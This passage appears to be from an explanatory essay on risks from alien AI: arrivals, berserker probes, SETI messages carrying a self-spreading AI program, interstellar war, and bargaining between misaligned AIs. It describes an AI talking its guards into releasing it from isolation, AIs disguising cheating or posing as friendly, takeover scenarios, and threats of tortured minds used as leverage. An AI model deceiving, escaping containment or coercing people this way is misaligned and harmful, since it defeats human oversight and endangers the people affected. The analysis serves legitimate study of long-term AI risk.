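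Cook applies the same idea to expanders. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible in the universe, should act as if there were a 0.2 per cent chance that we are alone. An average utilitarian, who cares about wellbeing per individual, should act as if the chance were between 70 and 94 per cent, unless trade with other expanders could be very profitable.

For a total utilitarian, this approach also removes the pessimism about q. Cook weights each possible world by the number of copies of us whose civilisations will expand, multiplied by the territory each will get. A world in which nearly all civilisations fail contains more copies of us, but a smaller share of them will get any territory. The two effects cancel, so a total utilitarian should plan on the chance of survival that ordinary evidence about war, disease and AI supports.

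## How an alien AI could reach or harm humanity

An alien AI might arrive in the solar system, act through machines that have long been here, or send a message. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) compare these dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* and conclude that those most popular in films are the least likely. They rank a harmful message as the most immediate danger and consider the danger from an invading fleet minuscule.

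### What an arrival would do to Earth

A paperclip maximiser would treat Earth as six billion trillion tonnes of raw material, about a third of it iron. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), a report on Kipping's model, compares self-replicating probes to property developers who clear a site without considering the small animals living there. Whether a probe would notice a young civilisation is debated.

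The AI could kill us without touching Earth. If it took Mercury apart and built a complete swarm near Mercury's orbit, sunlight would no longer reach us. The swarm's waste heat would give Earth about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation, which plants can't use.

Dismantling Earth itself would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about eight days. Getting rid of the heat would be harder than supplying the energy. On the same assumption as for Mercury, a body of Earth's size at 1,000 kelvin would need more than 250,000 years to radiate the heat away, and we would die near the start of that period.

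### The chance of an arrival in any one century

Turchin and Denkenberger treat an arrival as about equally likely at any time in Earth's history, which makes the chance for this century roughly one in 40 million. Naudé quotes Hanson's estimate that we will meet an expander in around 500 million years. If arrivals are that far apart on average, the chance in any century is one in 5 million.

Turchin and Denkenberger also give an example with civilisations a billion light years apart and probes that travel at half the speed of light. They put the chance of an arrival in the next 1,000 years at two in a million, and expect us to be far more powerful by then. But the journey takes two billion years at that speed, so the chance from their inputs is one in two million.

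We can't estimate how often alien AI arrives just from the fact that none has arrived so far, since an arrival would have left nobody to notice it. To get round this problem, Turchin and Denkenberger use an argument that Bostrom and others developed for disasters that leave no survivors. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. Earth formed fairly late, as many stars are much older than the Sun, so these disasters probably happen less than once in a billion years at any given place.

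The empty sky is further evidence that no arrival is close. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, Olson's geometry implies that when an AI's first probes reach us, its domain covers a share of the sky equal to

(1 − v) / 2

where v is its speed as a fraction of lightspeed. At 90 per cent of lightspeed, that is 5 per cent of the sky. If such an AI had started a billion light years away and were due this century, the 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies would have included several thousand that it had already reached. We would see many of them as they were more than ten million years after its arrival, and the survey found no galaxy that had obviously been taken over.

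This evidence is weaker for faster AIs. At 99 per cent of lightspeed, the domain covers only 0.5 per cent of the sky, and we would see the nearby galaxies in it as they were only a few million years after the AI reached them, perhaps before it had changed them much. The survey could also have missed an AI that ran cold or used little energy.

An AI might instead attack from a distance. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a calculation that a one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of lightspeed would hit with the energy of 130 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times that of all the world's nuclear weapons. They think such an attack is unlikely. Only an attacker within a hundred light years or so could know about our technology, and one that close should have had the time and ability to come here long ago. Its information would also be old, and we might have advanced a great deal by the time the projectile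 arrived.

### Machines that are already here

In Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, berserkers are self-replicating machines that seek out and destroy life. In 1983, the astronomer and novelist David Brin considered them as a serious explanation for the Fermi observation. In the main passage, quoted in *The Berserker Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022), Brin supposes that most civilisations send out friendly probes, but that one in 100, or one in 10,000, is paranoid and arms its probes to home in on radio signals. "It need only happen once", he wrote, for such probes to set the conditions for the whole Galaxy.

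This hypothesis requires few other assumptions. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecture summary of Brin's paper, points out that we would see nobody even if we kept optimistic values in the Drake equation and assumed that civilisations want to travel, because each civilisation would die shortly after it discovered radio.

No one has to build a berserker on purpose. Brin suggests in *Xenology* that a civilisation might release one by accident, and Centauri Dreams describes harmless scouts that become destructive as copying errors build up. A misaligned AI could produce either result.

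Carl Sagan argued that any civilisation able to build self-replicating probes would be wise enough not to, and would destroy any it came across. But a civilisation that has lost control of its AI can no longer make that choice. According to Universe Today, Duncan Forgan suggests that probes might turn into predators and wipe themselves out, which would leave the Galaxy quiet and fairly safe.

Our survival is good evidence against Brin's version. We have been broadcasting radio signals for about a century. A probe R light years away would detect them after R years and, travelling at a fraction v of lightspeed, would take another R/v years to get here. At a tenth of lightspeed, the total is 11R years, so any probe within about nine light years that was waiting for radio signals should have reached us by now. At half of lightspeed, the same applies to any within about 33 light years. A berserker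 stationed in our own solar system would have detected us within hours or days.

Hidden alien machines may be waiting for us to do something that triggers an attack. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that they might act only when we are about to build an AI that can improve itself, because we would not threaten their owner before then. Our survival is not evidence against this, since any civilisation still around to discuss the question has not yet triggered an attack. They also cite Sandberg and Armstrong, who found the berserker scenario unlikely because we are still here and see no wars between probes.

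It is also hard to see why machines meant to prevent rivals would wait so long. Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for hundreds of millions of years, and the machines could have sterilised the planet when nothing on it could resist. An AI that wanted only raw materials, such as a paperclip maximiser, would have started consuming Earth on arrival. Waiting makes sense only for an AI that gains something from living planets, such as information.

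The physicist Adrian Kent proposed a variant in which many species hide from one another because predators attack the conspicuous ones. In Overcoming Bias' *On Berserkers*, Hanson objected that Kent had offered only fragments of strategy, and wanted a model of a stable situation in which each species' behaviour makes sense given what the others do. Kent himself had raised the problem of why a predator that defeats another does not take over. Hanson also doubted that inhabited planets are worth much more than empty ones. He thought they would matter mainly as a source of competitors, which is a reason to attack them early.

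### Naudé's case for an existential risk

Naudé gives two reasons to regard alien AI as an existential risk. One is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, which holds that civilisations hide from one another for safety. Any that reveals itself risks destruction, because no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions and a weak one may suddenly become strong.

He illustrates this with a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and aliens who hear us can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys us and removes a possible future threat to them, while every other outcome is worth nothing to either side. The aliens' best move is therefore to strike, so ours is not to broadcast.

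This result depends on the payoffs. The game assigns no value to a friendly exchange and no penalty to a strike, although Naudé notes that a strike might reveal the attacker's position. If that risk outweighed the benefit of removing us, the aliens would leave us alone. The benefit may also be small for an AI millions of years ahead of us, because it would have little to fear from us.

Naudé's other reason is that resources are finite, so an AI has an incentive to take the solar system before we expand beyond it. This argument is stronger because it applies even to an AI that does not fear us.

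Naudé concludes that humanity should speed up its own work on AI, keep its economies growing and put more effort into explaining the Fermi observation. He argues that without a superintelligence of our own, we would eventually lose to an alien one. But if the chance of an arrival is one in 5 million per century, taking an extra century to build AI safely would add almost nothing to the danger from aliens. Naudé also warns that both arguments may reflect human bias. AIs that did not evolve might cooperate or avoid each other, and might explore the Galaxy with remote sensors instead of travelling.

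### Messages that carry a program

A radio message travels at the speed of light, so it can reach us long before any probe. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an alien AI that spreads this way. It sends a message that persuades whoever receives it to build and run a copy of the AI, and the copy then uses their planet to send the message on. Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda* used the idea much earlier. Because each copy sends more of these messages, Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to outnumber every other kind.

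They think a civilisation is vulnerable only between building its first computers and building an advanced AI of its own. They also consider listening more dangerous than broadcasting. Our own signals will reach only the nearest few hundred light years in the time that matters, but we might receive a message from a billion light years away, a region with perhaps 10¹⁰ times as many stars. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, sets out the conditions for such an attack to work, which include the existence of aliens and the possibility of AI. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

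In a 2022 analysis that Naudé cites, Matthew Barnett calculated how often a message could arrive before the probes do. As in Olson's model, probes travelling at a fraction v of lightspeed have yet to reach a share 1 − v³ of the volume that the messages have covered. That share is 27 per cent at 90 per cent of lightspeed and 3 per cent at 99 per cent, and civilisations within it could receive a message before the probes arrive.

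Those civilisations could also see the AI's domain, if it is visible at all. Barnett therefore considers very fast expansion and the empty sky the best reasons to think that listening is safe. An AI with the power of a galaxy could build a beacon as bright as a quasar, which we could see from across the universe. Astronomers have found no such beacon, which suggests that no such AI is near us or that none is trying hard to get our attention.

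Barnett still thinks the danger could be real, because an AI might choose a signal that only civilisations with advanced technology could detect. If astronomers had found a message in the 1930s, when they first detected radio waves from space, they would have had decades to study it before anyone had a computer able to run a complex program. A sender that wanted people to run its program without much thought would prefer to be discovered later.

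He is about 99 per cent confident that at least one of the reassuring arguments makes the risk minimal. If none of them does, he puts the chance that SETI directly causes human extinction in the next 1,000 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Together these give

0.01 × (0.1 to 0.2) = 0.1 to 0.2 per cent

This is 500 to 1,000 times the chance of a physical arrival over the same period, if arrivals are 500 million years apart. However, Barnett describes his estimate as highly non-robust, and the 10 to 20 per cent looks high. An AI near enough to reach us must be transmitting, we must detect and understand the message, someone must run the program, and people must be unable to stop it. If each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent.

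Critics doubt that anyone could write such a message. The sender would have to make itself understood by a species it had never met, and write a program that would work on machines of unknown design even if part of the signal were lost. One critic put the overall risk at trillionths of a per cent. Barnett replied that any two species live in the same universe and so probably share some concepts, such as atoms. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language that started from mathematics and was meant to be understandable to aliens.

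Another participant in that debate pointed out that a civilisation that deliberately runs a program is far easier to harm than one that only examines it. The danger therefore depends largely on what people do with a message once they understand it.

A message could also come from an AI that serves its makers' values. Paul Christiano argued that if we are likely to lose control of our own AI, taking a chance on an alien one might improve the outcome. Wei Dai was sceptical. The argument would also be hard to act on, because a misaligned AI would have strong reason to pose as a friendly one.

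### Whether anyone can make a message safe

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain a complex message is harmless. People can study a simple picture or plain text on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A threat might cause panic, and a longer text might demoralise its readers. A long technical or compressed message would require a computer, and following its instructions could mean running code that nobody fully understands.

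They think isolating the computer would not remove all the risk, because a sufficiently intelligent program might persuade its guards to let it out. They add that if there is some chance of escape in each period, the program will get out eventually. That follows only if the experiment continues indefinitely and the chance does not shrink towards zero. With a 0.1 per cent chance of escape each year, for example, a ten-year experiment would have about a 1 per cent chance of ending in an escape.

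The only way to avoid the risk entirely would be to destroy the message unread. Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read one, because they judge the risk to be very small and the possible benefits very large, though they offer no calculation to support this. Destroying the message might not work, because no government can keep the signal secret if it repeats and amateurs can receive it.

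### The rules for a detected signal

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) sets out what researchers should do if they find a signal. It replaces a 2010 version written mainly for radio searches. The Academy's first rules date from 1989. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) describe the revision, which began in 2022. They invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft in August 2025, and 30 did. In *A new version of the SETI protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report that the Academy's SETI committee approved the final text in a vote held between December 2025 and January 2026.

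Under the new rules, discoverers should first check a candidate signal, ideally with other organisations and different instruments. They don't have to disclose these checks until they have confirmed the discovery. They should then promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A peer-reviewed report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". At least two archives in different places should store the data in a form scientists can use.

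The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says nobody should reply to an alien signal until after international consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies. It also plans a permanent sub-committee, with experts in ethics, law and social science, to advise on the consequences of a discovery.

The declaration has no clause on messages whose content might be harmful. The "precautionary protocols" it asks for are meant to protect the evidence rather than the people who read it. Barnett criticised the 2010 rules for recommending full publication and proposed that someone review a signal before it becomes public. The 2026 rules still recommend full publication, and they require peer review to confirm that the discovery is real. A safety review could delay the message's spread, but it probably couldn't keep the message secret for long. A sender that doesn't know when anyone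 will be listening has to keep repeating its message, so others would soon pick it up.

### Warning others about our own AI

If humans build a misaligned AI, other civilisations could face the same dangers from Earth. Under a 2025 proposal, we would broadcast a warning while we still control our transmitters. We would tell any listeners that Earth may soon lose control of an AI, and that they should not run or build anything based on later messages from Earth until they have checked who sent them.

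Supporters argue that the warning could also protect us. An AI deciding whether to seize power on Earth would expect to gain less if other civilisations were ready for its messages, so it would have slightly less reason to take the risk. We could also use the warning to ask its recipients to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well. An AI that thought it might meet those recipients would then have some reason to spare us.

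Critics reply that we don't know where to aim, and that a signal strong enough to detect at such distances would take an enormous amount of energy. They add that any civilisation near enough to hear us soon may already know about us, and that older civilisations could tell younger ones. They also argue that the money would do more good if spent on people who need help now.

The effect on the AI's decision would probably be tiny. Supporters suggest the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, as a target. If a civilisation there ignored the AI's messages, probes travelling at 99 per cent of lightspeed would arrive only about 25,000 years after the first message. Such a delay would hardly deter an AI that plans over billions of years. The effect would be larger if the probes were slow, since at a tenth of lightspeed they would arrive more than 22 million years after the first message.

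The Academy's declaration would not prevent such a broadcast, because it doesn't cover messages sent before anyone has confirmed a signal from elsewhere.

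## What happens when expanding civilisations meet

Models of expanding civilisations usually don't cover what happens after two of them meet. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, each domain grows until it touches another. Olson assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it, and that nobody shares or fights. He expects borders to be thin, because probes could fill a galaxy in less time than they need to reach the next one.

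Without an agreement between the two sides, such a border lasts only if attacking would use more energy than it gains. Suppose a galaxy is worth R joules to an attacker, who must spend k joules to overcome each joule of defence. The defender can make conquest unprofitable by spending R/k joules. If k is 100, the defence takes 1 per cent of what the galaxy is worth. If k is less than 1, an adequate defence takes more energy than the galaxy is worth.

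### Attack and defence between galaxies

In *War in space*, Wiblin presents an analysis by Beren Millidge, the blogger who doubted that probes would last, of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker's swarms could aim their lasers together and put 10³⁵ watts on a planet-sized target, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few milliseconds (Wiblin says microseconds, but his own figures don't support that). The defender would get no warning, because the beam travels at the speed of light.

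Lasers are hard to aim over intergalactic distances. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so by the time a beam arrived, the attacker's information about the target would be five million years old. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere.

Fast projectiles can steer as they approach, but they give the defender time to respond. At 90 per cent of lightspeed, a projectile from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could deflect it instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second, given a light year away, would make it miss by 35,000 kilometres. A one-tonne projectile at that speed carries 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, and giving it that push using only light pressure would take about 7 × 10¹¹ joules, less than a hundred-millionth as much. The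 defender's real advantage would be smaller, because the projectile can steer back and much of the light would miss.

To slow down, an invasion fleet has to point its exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would almost always survive, and that whoever settled a galaxy first would keep it. Even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one.

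The defender would have to give up a lot of energy to prepare, though, because it would have to move its industry away from the stars and into billions of wandering habitats. A Dyson swarm is a simple way to use a star's energy, but it is also an easy target. An AI that had never met a rival would have to decide how much energy to give up to protect itself against one.

Territory near a border would also be newly settled. If both sides expand at 80 per cent of lightspeed, the side that settles a galaxy 40 million light years inside its border has 100 million years to prepare before the rival's probes can reach it. Curtis and colleagues estimate that settling a galaxy takes no longer than that, so the vulnerable strip would be at most about 40 million light years deep on each side. Fighting would be most evenly matched in galaxies that both sides reached at about the same time, because their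 information about each other would be thousands of years old instead of millions.

These conclusions come from applying physics to machines that nobody has designed, and they depend on the assumption that the attacker wants resources. An AI that wanted to destroy its neighbour might accept the losses, although Wiblin thinks it could often get what it wanted and lose less by negotiating.

### Destroying what cannot be held

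A side that is losing can destroy what it is about to lose, or threaten to. A paperclip maximiser would make no paperclips by burning up a galaxy's fuel, but it might keep the galaxy if its rival believed the threat.

The most extreme weapon of this kind is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk has an appendix on civilisations that trigger such a bubble by accident or as a scorched-earth tactic. In his example, if one civilisation in 1,000 does this soon after reaching our stage, the bubbles eventually consume about half of space. The result depends on how common civilisations are, and nobody knows whether triggering vacuum decay is possible.

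If it is possible, a weak civilisation could deter a strong one, and the strong one would have a reason to destroy newcomers before they learned how to do it. Cook suggests that cautious expanders might give up some growth and use their resources sooner.

The accelerating expansion of the universe would put part of a spreading civilisation permanently out of reach of some disasters. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that probes flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light would achieve this, but speed alone is not enough, because a bubble growing at lightspeed eventually catches anything slower. With accelerating expansion, if a colony is so distant that it can never signal home, no disaster that starts at home after the colony's founding can reach it. By Olson's formula, this protects about five-sixths of the final territory of an AI that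 expands at 80 per cent of lightspeed. It does not protect a colony from a bubble that starts nearby, for instance in a war at the border.

### Dividing matter or merging goals

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both claim the same 100 galaxies. A war would use up 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the other 80. Fighting would therefore get each side 40 galaxies on average, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40, even if they share no values and don't care about fairness.

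The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about human societies, where secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise waste on conflict. He adds that this benefit usually depends on the parties being similarly powerful. If the paperclip maximiser had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would use up only one galaxy, the staple maximiser would gain about five galaxies on average by fighting and could not get much more by bargaining.

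How much an AI would give up for peace also depends on its goal. Bostrom (2024) points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would be indifferent between the two, so the risk of losing a war would not in itself make it more willing to compromise.

The two AIs could also replace themselves with a single AI that pursued both goals, which would save them the cost of guarding a border. The obvious design would maximise a weighted sum of paperclips, P, and staples, S:

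U = wP + (1 − w)S

If a tonne of steel can make the same number of paperclips or staples, this AI would make only paperclips whenever w was above one half, so the staple maximiser would refuse. An AI that maximised Pʷ × S¹⁻ʷ would instead use a share w of the steel for paperclips and the rest for staples, and the original AIs could bargain over w.

AIs that want the same outcome would have nothing to bargain about. Bostrom raises the possibility that most alignment failures, in any civilisation, produce the same goal. Two paperclip maximisers from different galaxies would be allies, since each would value the other's paperclips as much as its own. But two AIs that each wanted a high reward for themselves would still compete.

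Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit both. If each of our two AIs thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 galaxies from war, and no division of the 100 galaxies can give both that many. They could correct their estimates by revealing their strength to each other, but that might also reveal where to strike.

Each side would also have to check that the other meant to keep its word. An AI could let the other side inspect its program, but one that planned to cheat would have reason to make the program look honest. The two sides might be safer building the merged AI together, with each checking every part, and then handing over control to it. Neither could easily rule out that the other had hidden weapons somewhere in a million galaxies.

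Distance makes promises harder to keep. Olson calculates how many messages a colony and its home galaxy could exchange before cosmic expansion cut them off, counting each direction separately. From the Milky Way, the limit is about 2,770 messages for the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, but about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. If an AI expanded at 80 per cent of lightspeed, colonies in only about 6 per cent of its final territory could send a question home and receive an answer. Most border colonies would therefore have to negotiate for themselves, and the AI at home would never learn what they had agreed.

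This limit might also prevent some meetings. An AI that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from colonies too far away to ever send anything back, so Olson expects it to stop expanding at that distance, which is 7.4 billion light years if it expands at 80 per cent of lightspeed. Expansion would continue if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, even if the colonies' goals had changed along the way.

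### Suffering as a weapon

A paperclip maximiser might threaten to melt a staple maximiser's staples. Against founders who had kept control of their AI, it could threaten to create conscious minds and torture them, even though it has no interest in suffering for its own sake. This threat would work better the more compassionate the founders were.

An AI that never gave in to threats would give others little reason to make them. But it might meet a rival that had already committed itself to carrying out its threats. If neither backed down, the rival would cause the suffering it had threatened, and nobody would gain from it.

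Conflict could also cause suffering less deliberately. An AI might study its rivals by running simulations that contain conscious people, and the machines that fight might be conscious too. A single AI with no rivals would have fewer reasons to create minds that suffer. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering might therefore prefer a universe that one AI had filled with something worthless, such as paperclips, to one divided between AIs at war. This is conjecture, and it depends on whether digital minds can suffer.

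Concern about suffering could start a war. Carlsmith thinks it would probably be right to leave a peaceful civilisation mostly alone if it made paperclips and caused no suffering. He still thinks that turning nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares a race for empty galaxies to two countries competing to settle uninhabited land, not to an invasion. However, he accepts that preventing torture can justify crossing a border. A cruel AI might therefore have to fight neighbours who would have tolerated a harmless one.

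Cook thinks people alive now might be able to reduce the chance of such conflicts, because the first powerful AI's values, commitments and way of making decisions may become permanent. He cites a 2020 research agenda by Clifton on preventing failures of cooperation between AIs.

### Cooperation without contact

Most expanding civilisations in a very large universe could never meet or exchange signals. They might still cooperate through a mechanism that Caspar Oesterheld described in 2017. Cook cites it as a possible way to trade with civilisations outside the reachable universe.

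Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make three staples from the ore it would need for one paperclip. In an unreachable region, a staple maximiser can make three paperclips from the ore it would need for one staple. Each cares about the total number of its own product, wherever it is. If each gives up one unit of its own product to make three of the other's, both totals rise by two. Neither could ever find out whether the other had done its part.

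An AI that considered only what its own actions cause would keep its ore, because it can't affect the distant AI. But if the two reason in similar ways, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. If an AI's decision to cooperate raises the probability that the other cooperates by q, it gives up one unit and expects to gain 3q units, which is worthwhile if q is more than a third.

This is called evidential cooperation, and philosophers dispute whether an agent should act on evidence about things it can't influence. Even if it should, each AI would have to guess what the others want and how similarly they think. We have no estimate of q for minds that arose in different galaxies.

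Bostrom takes the idea much further, arguing that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host could exist even if we are alone in the observable universe, because the whole universe may be infinite or one of many.

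Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the agent or group of agents whose preferences dominate at the scale of the cosmos. The host might care what happens in places it can't reach. It could influence those places by predicting how their inhabitants behave and adjusting what it does in the places it controls in response. If its members also adjusted to one another, they might arrive at shared rules, which Bostrom calls cosmic norms. He concludes that we have moral and self-interested reasons to build AI that respects those norms, and that the host might care more about whether an AI is cooperative and easily satisfied than about its particular goal.

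*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this argument relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. An infinite universe would contain powerful beings, but it would also contain others that want the opposite. Bostrom allows that the host might be divided or at war. The existence of a host gives us no guidance unless its members agree on something and we can work out what it is.

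### Would an AI spare its makers?

The AI researcher Nate Soares rejects some people's hope that a misaligned AI would leave its makers a planet or a few stars because a wise agent cooperates. A paperclip maximiser cooperates when doing so gets it more paperclips, which happens only if the other side's behaviour depends on what the AI does. People who build such an AI by accident have offered it no deal and could not tell whether it would keep one. Once it has taken over, sparing them would leave it with less matter for paperclips and give it nothing in return.

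*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replies that someone else could reward the AI for sparing its makers. If humans, or a species like us, control their AI and settle many galaxies, they could run simulations of young civilisations whose AIs have just taken over. They would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that commits to leaving its makers alive and free. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations.

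If s is the probability that it is, sparing the Earth gains the AI ten planets with probability s and costs it one planet with probability 1 − s. Sparing the Earth pays if

10s > 1 − s

which means that s must be more than one in eleven. An AI that cared only about protecting its own reward would need even less persuading, since one more planet would hardly help it. It would have to make its commitment early, before it became clever enough to tell a simulation from reality.

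In replies that Matolcsi quotes, Soares argues that humanity's failure may already be almost certain, even if we don't know it. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, it would happen in about one case in 4 × 10²². Even if the humans in the successful cases offered every star in 20 billion galaxies, that would come to only about a twentieth of a star for each AI that took over. Soares also doubts that simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular, or that people who succeeded would spend their resources this way.

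Matolcsi points out that the civilisations offering the reward could come from histories that split from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled, and says he would contribute himself. If similar species elsewhere also offered rewards, the AI's estimate of s would not depend only on humanity's chances. The argument is weakest in explaining why the AI should expect this reward rather than some other. Another simulator might reward the most efficient paperclip maker, and the AI would have to weigh every such possibility. The civilisations offering the reward also give up several planets that they could have filled with people for each planet spared.

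An AI that expected to meet neighbours could have a simpler reason to preserve its makers that doesn't involve simulations. It could scan their brains and sell the scans to any compassionate civilisation it met. Olson cites estimates of hundreds of terabytes for the information in a human brain, and hundreds of petabytes for what a gram of DNA can store. Scans of eight billion people would therefore fit into roughly eight tonnes of DNA, and even a tiny chance of finding a buyer might justify keeping the scans. But the people would still have died, their revival would depend on the buyer, and a market in stored minds would tempt other AIs to take hostages.

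### When another expander comes into view

If astronomers found an expanding domain, we would know that some galaxies we might have settled were already lost. Olson calculates how many, assuming that the rival has only just become visible, that we set out at once, and that both sides travel at the same top speed. Suppose the rival started three billion light years away and expands at 90 per cent of lightspeed. By the time we see it start, it has covered 90 per cent of the distance to us. We would meet it halfway across the remaining gap, only 150 million light years from here.

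We would keep more in other directions, but higher speeds eventually hurt us. With the same starting distance, Olson's formula gives these shares of the galaxies that light leaving now could reach:

| Top speed of both sides | Our share with no rival | Our share after the sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of lightspeed | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 42% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.6% |

Up to about 75 per cent of lightspeed, faster probes would gain us more territory than the rival's head start took away. Above that speed, the head start matters more. The rival's distance makes surprisingly little difference. Over a wide range of speeds, our final territory would differ by less than a factor of two between a rival that started just outside our supercluster and one that started eight billion light years away.

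Two rivals that both started three billion light years away could cut off our expansion in every direction. If we saw them 90 degrees apart in the sky, this would happen at expansion speeds above 76 per cent of lightspeed. If they were on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold would be 29 per cent. Olson calls these best cases, because we might first see a rival when its expansion was already well advanced, and others might not be visible yet.

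A sighting would give us a reason to send our first probes towards the rival, since galaxies in the opposite direction would stay free for longer. It would not be a reason to rush, because in the example at 90 per cent of lightspeed, waiting a million years would move the border only 450,000 light years closer to us, about 0.3 per cent of the distance to it. If we never left, the rival's probes would take roughly 330 million years to reach us.

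## What rival claims to the galaxies imply for priorities on Earth

If humanity dies out before it leaves the solar system, an expanding alien civilisation could later settle the galaxies humanity might have reached. But if humanity builds a misaligned AI that kills everyone and then spreads, later arrivals will find those galaxies occupied. Everyone on Earth is dead in both cases, so the difference matters only to someone who cares what happens in other galaxies and thinks aliens might do something worthwhile there.

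*Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* illustrates this asymmetry by supposing that there is one civilisation for every 100 galaxies, and that each can reach its own hundred and its neighbours'. If an engineered plague wiped out humanity, a neighbour could still settle our hundred. A rogue AI that could seize the Earth could probably seize our hundred galaxies too, and would keep the neighbours out. The post concludes that we should put more effort into preventing risks like rogue AI than other kinds of extinction. A participant in *Worse than an unaligned AGI* would similarly rather take the chance that a decent alien civilisation gets the universe than leave it to a paperclip maximiser, even one that kept humanity's memories.

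How much worse the AI is depends on how much of our share others would take, and on what they would do with it.

### How much others would take

Lukas Finnveden estimated the share in 2019. He starts with x, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce an expander. By his count, about N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ such planets formed early enough and near enough for an expander from any of them to have reached the Milky Way by now. The chance that none did is

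(1 − x)^N ≈ exp(−xN)

He then applies the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours a high x because civilisations like ours are more common if life and intelligence arise easily. If every order of magnitude of x starts out about equally likely, each ends up with a weight proportional to

x × exp(−xN)

This is largest when x = 1/N, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that value, expanders are roughly as common as they can be without making it surprising that none has reached us.

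Finnveden put these rates into a simulation that runs until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. In it, expanders travel at 80 per cent of lightspeed, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. On average, others would have taken 95 per cent of the space we could reach before we got there. If we never set out, others would eventually take about 70 per cent of the remaining 5 per cent, and the rest would stay empty.

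The 5 per cent is an average over very different cases. At the median value of x, we would be first to only 0.5 per cent of the space within our reach, and if we didn't take it, others would eventually take almost all of it. Lower values of x are less likely, but would give us so much more territory that they raise the average tenfold.

Finnveden's more detailed results give 64 per cent for his central inputs, instead of 70. When he varied the inputs, the share ranged from about 50 to about 80 per cent and was highest in cases where habitable planets form late. SIA also gives those cases more weight, because they put more civilisations at our date. His rounded figure of 70 per cent probably allows for this. In a later comment, he was confident only that the share lies between 30 and 95 per cent.

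Probe speed makes little difference to the result. If probes are faster, expanders must be rarer for our galaxy to still be unclaimed, but each expander also claims more space. These two effects cancel as long as probes can stop and relaunch.

The 95 per cent of galaxies that others would reach before us are lost to us whether we die out, build a misaligned AI or flourish. Losing them makes every disaster on Earth a smaller loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change which disasters are worse.

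### Whether our choices are evidence about other planets

In a series of posts in 2025, Maxime Riché estimated that other civilisations would recover 84 per cent of the resources we would leave unused if we never expanded, a figure from Cook's model of expanding civilisations. For a more cautious estimate, he used the 64 per cent from Finnveden's central inputs.

Both estimates rely on a disputed view about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, we judge an action by what it would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, we judge it by how good an outcome we should expect if we learned that we had chosen it. The two theories differ when somebody else's choice is linked to ours but we can't influence it. In a large enough universe, for example, some distant planets contain exact copies of us, who will choose whatever we choose. A causal decision theorist ignores the results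 on those planets because nothing we do can affect them, while an evidential decision theorist counts them along with the results on ours.

This greatly affects the share that others would recover. Suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely. A sparse universe has one Earth, which could settle 100 galaxies that nobody else would ever use. A crowded universe has 100 copies of Earth. Each could settle 10 galaxies, and others would use 9 of them if it didn't.

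| Decision theory | Expected galaxies at stake | Number that others would use without us | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | ½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55 | ½ × 9 = 4.5 | 8% |
| Evidential | ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 × 10 = 550 | ½ × 100 × 9 = 450 | 82% |

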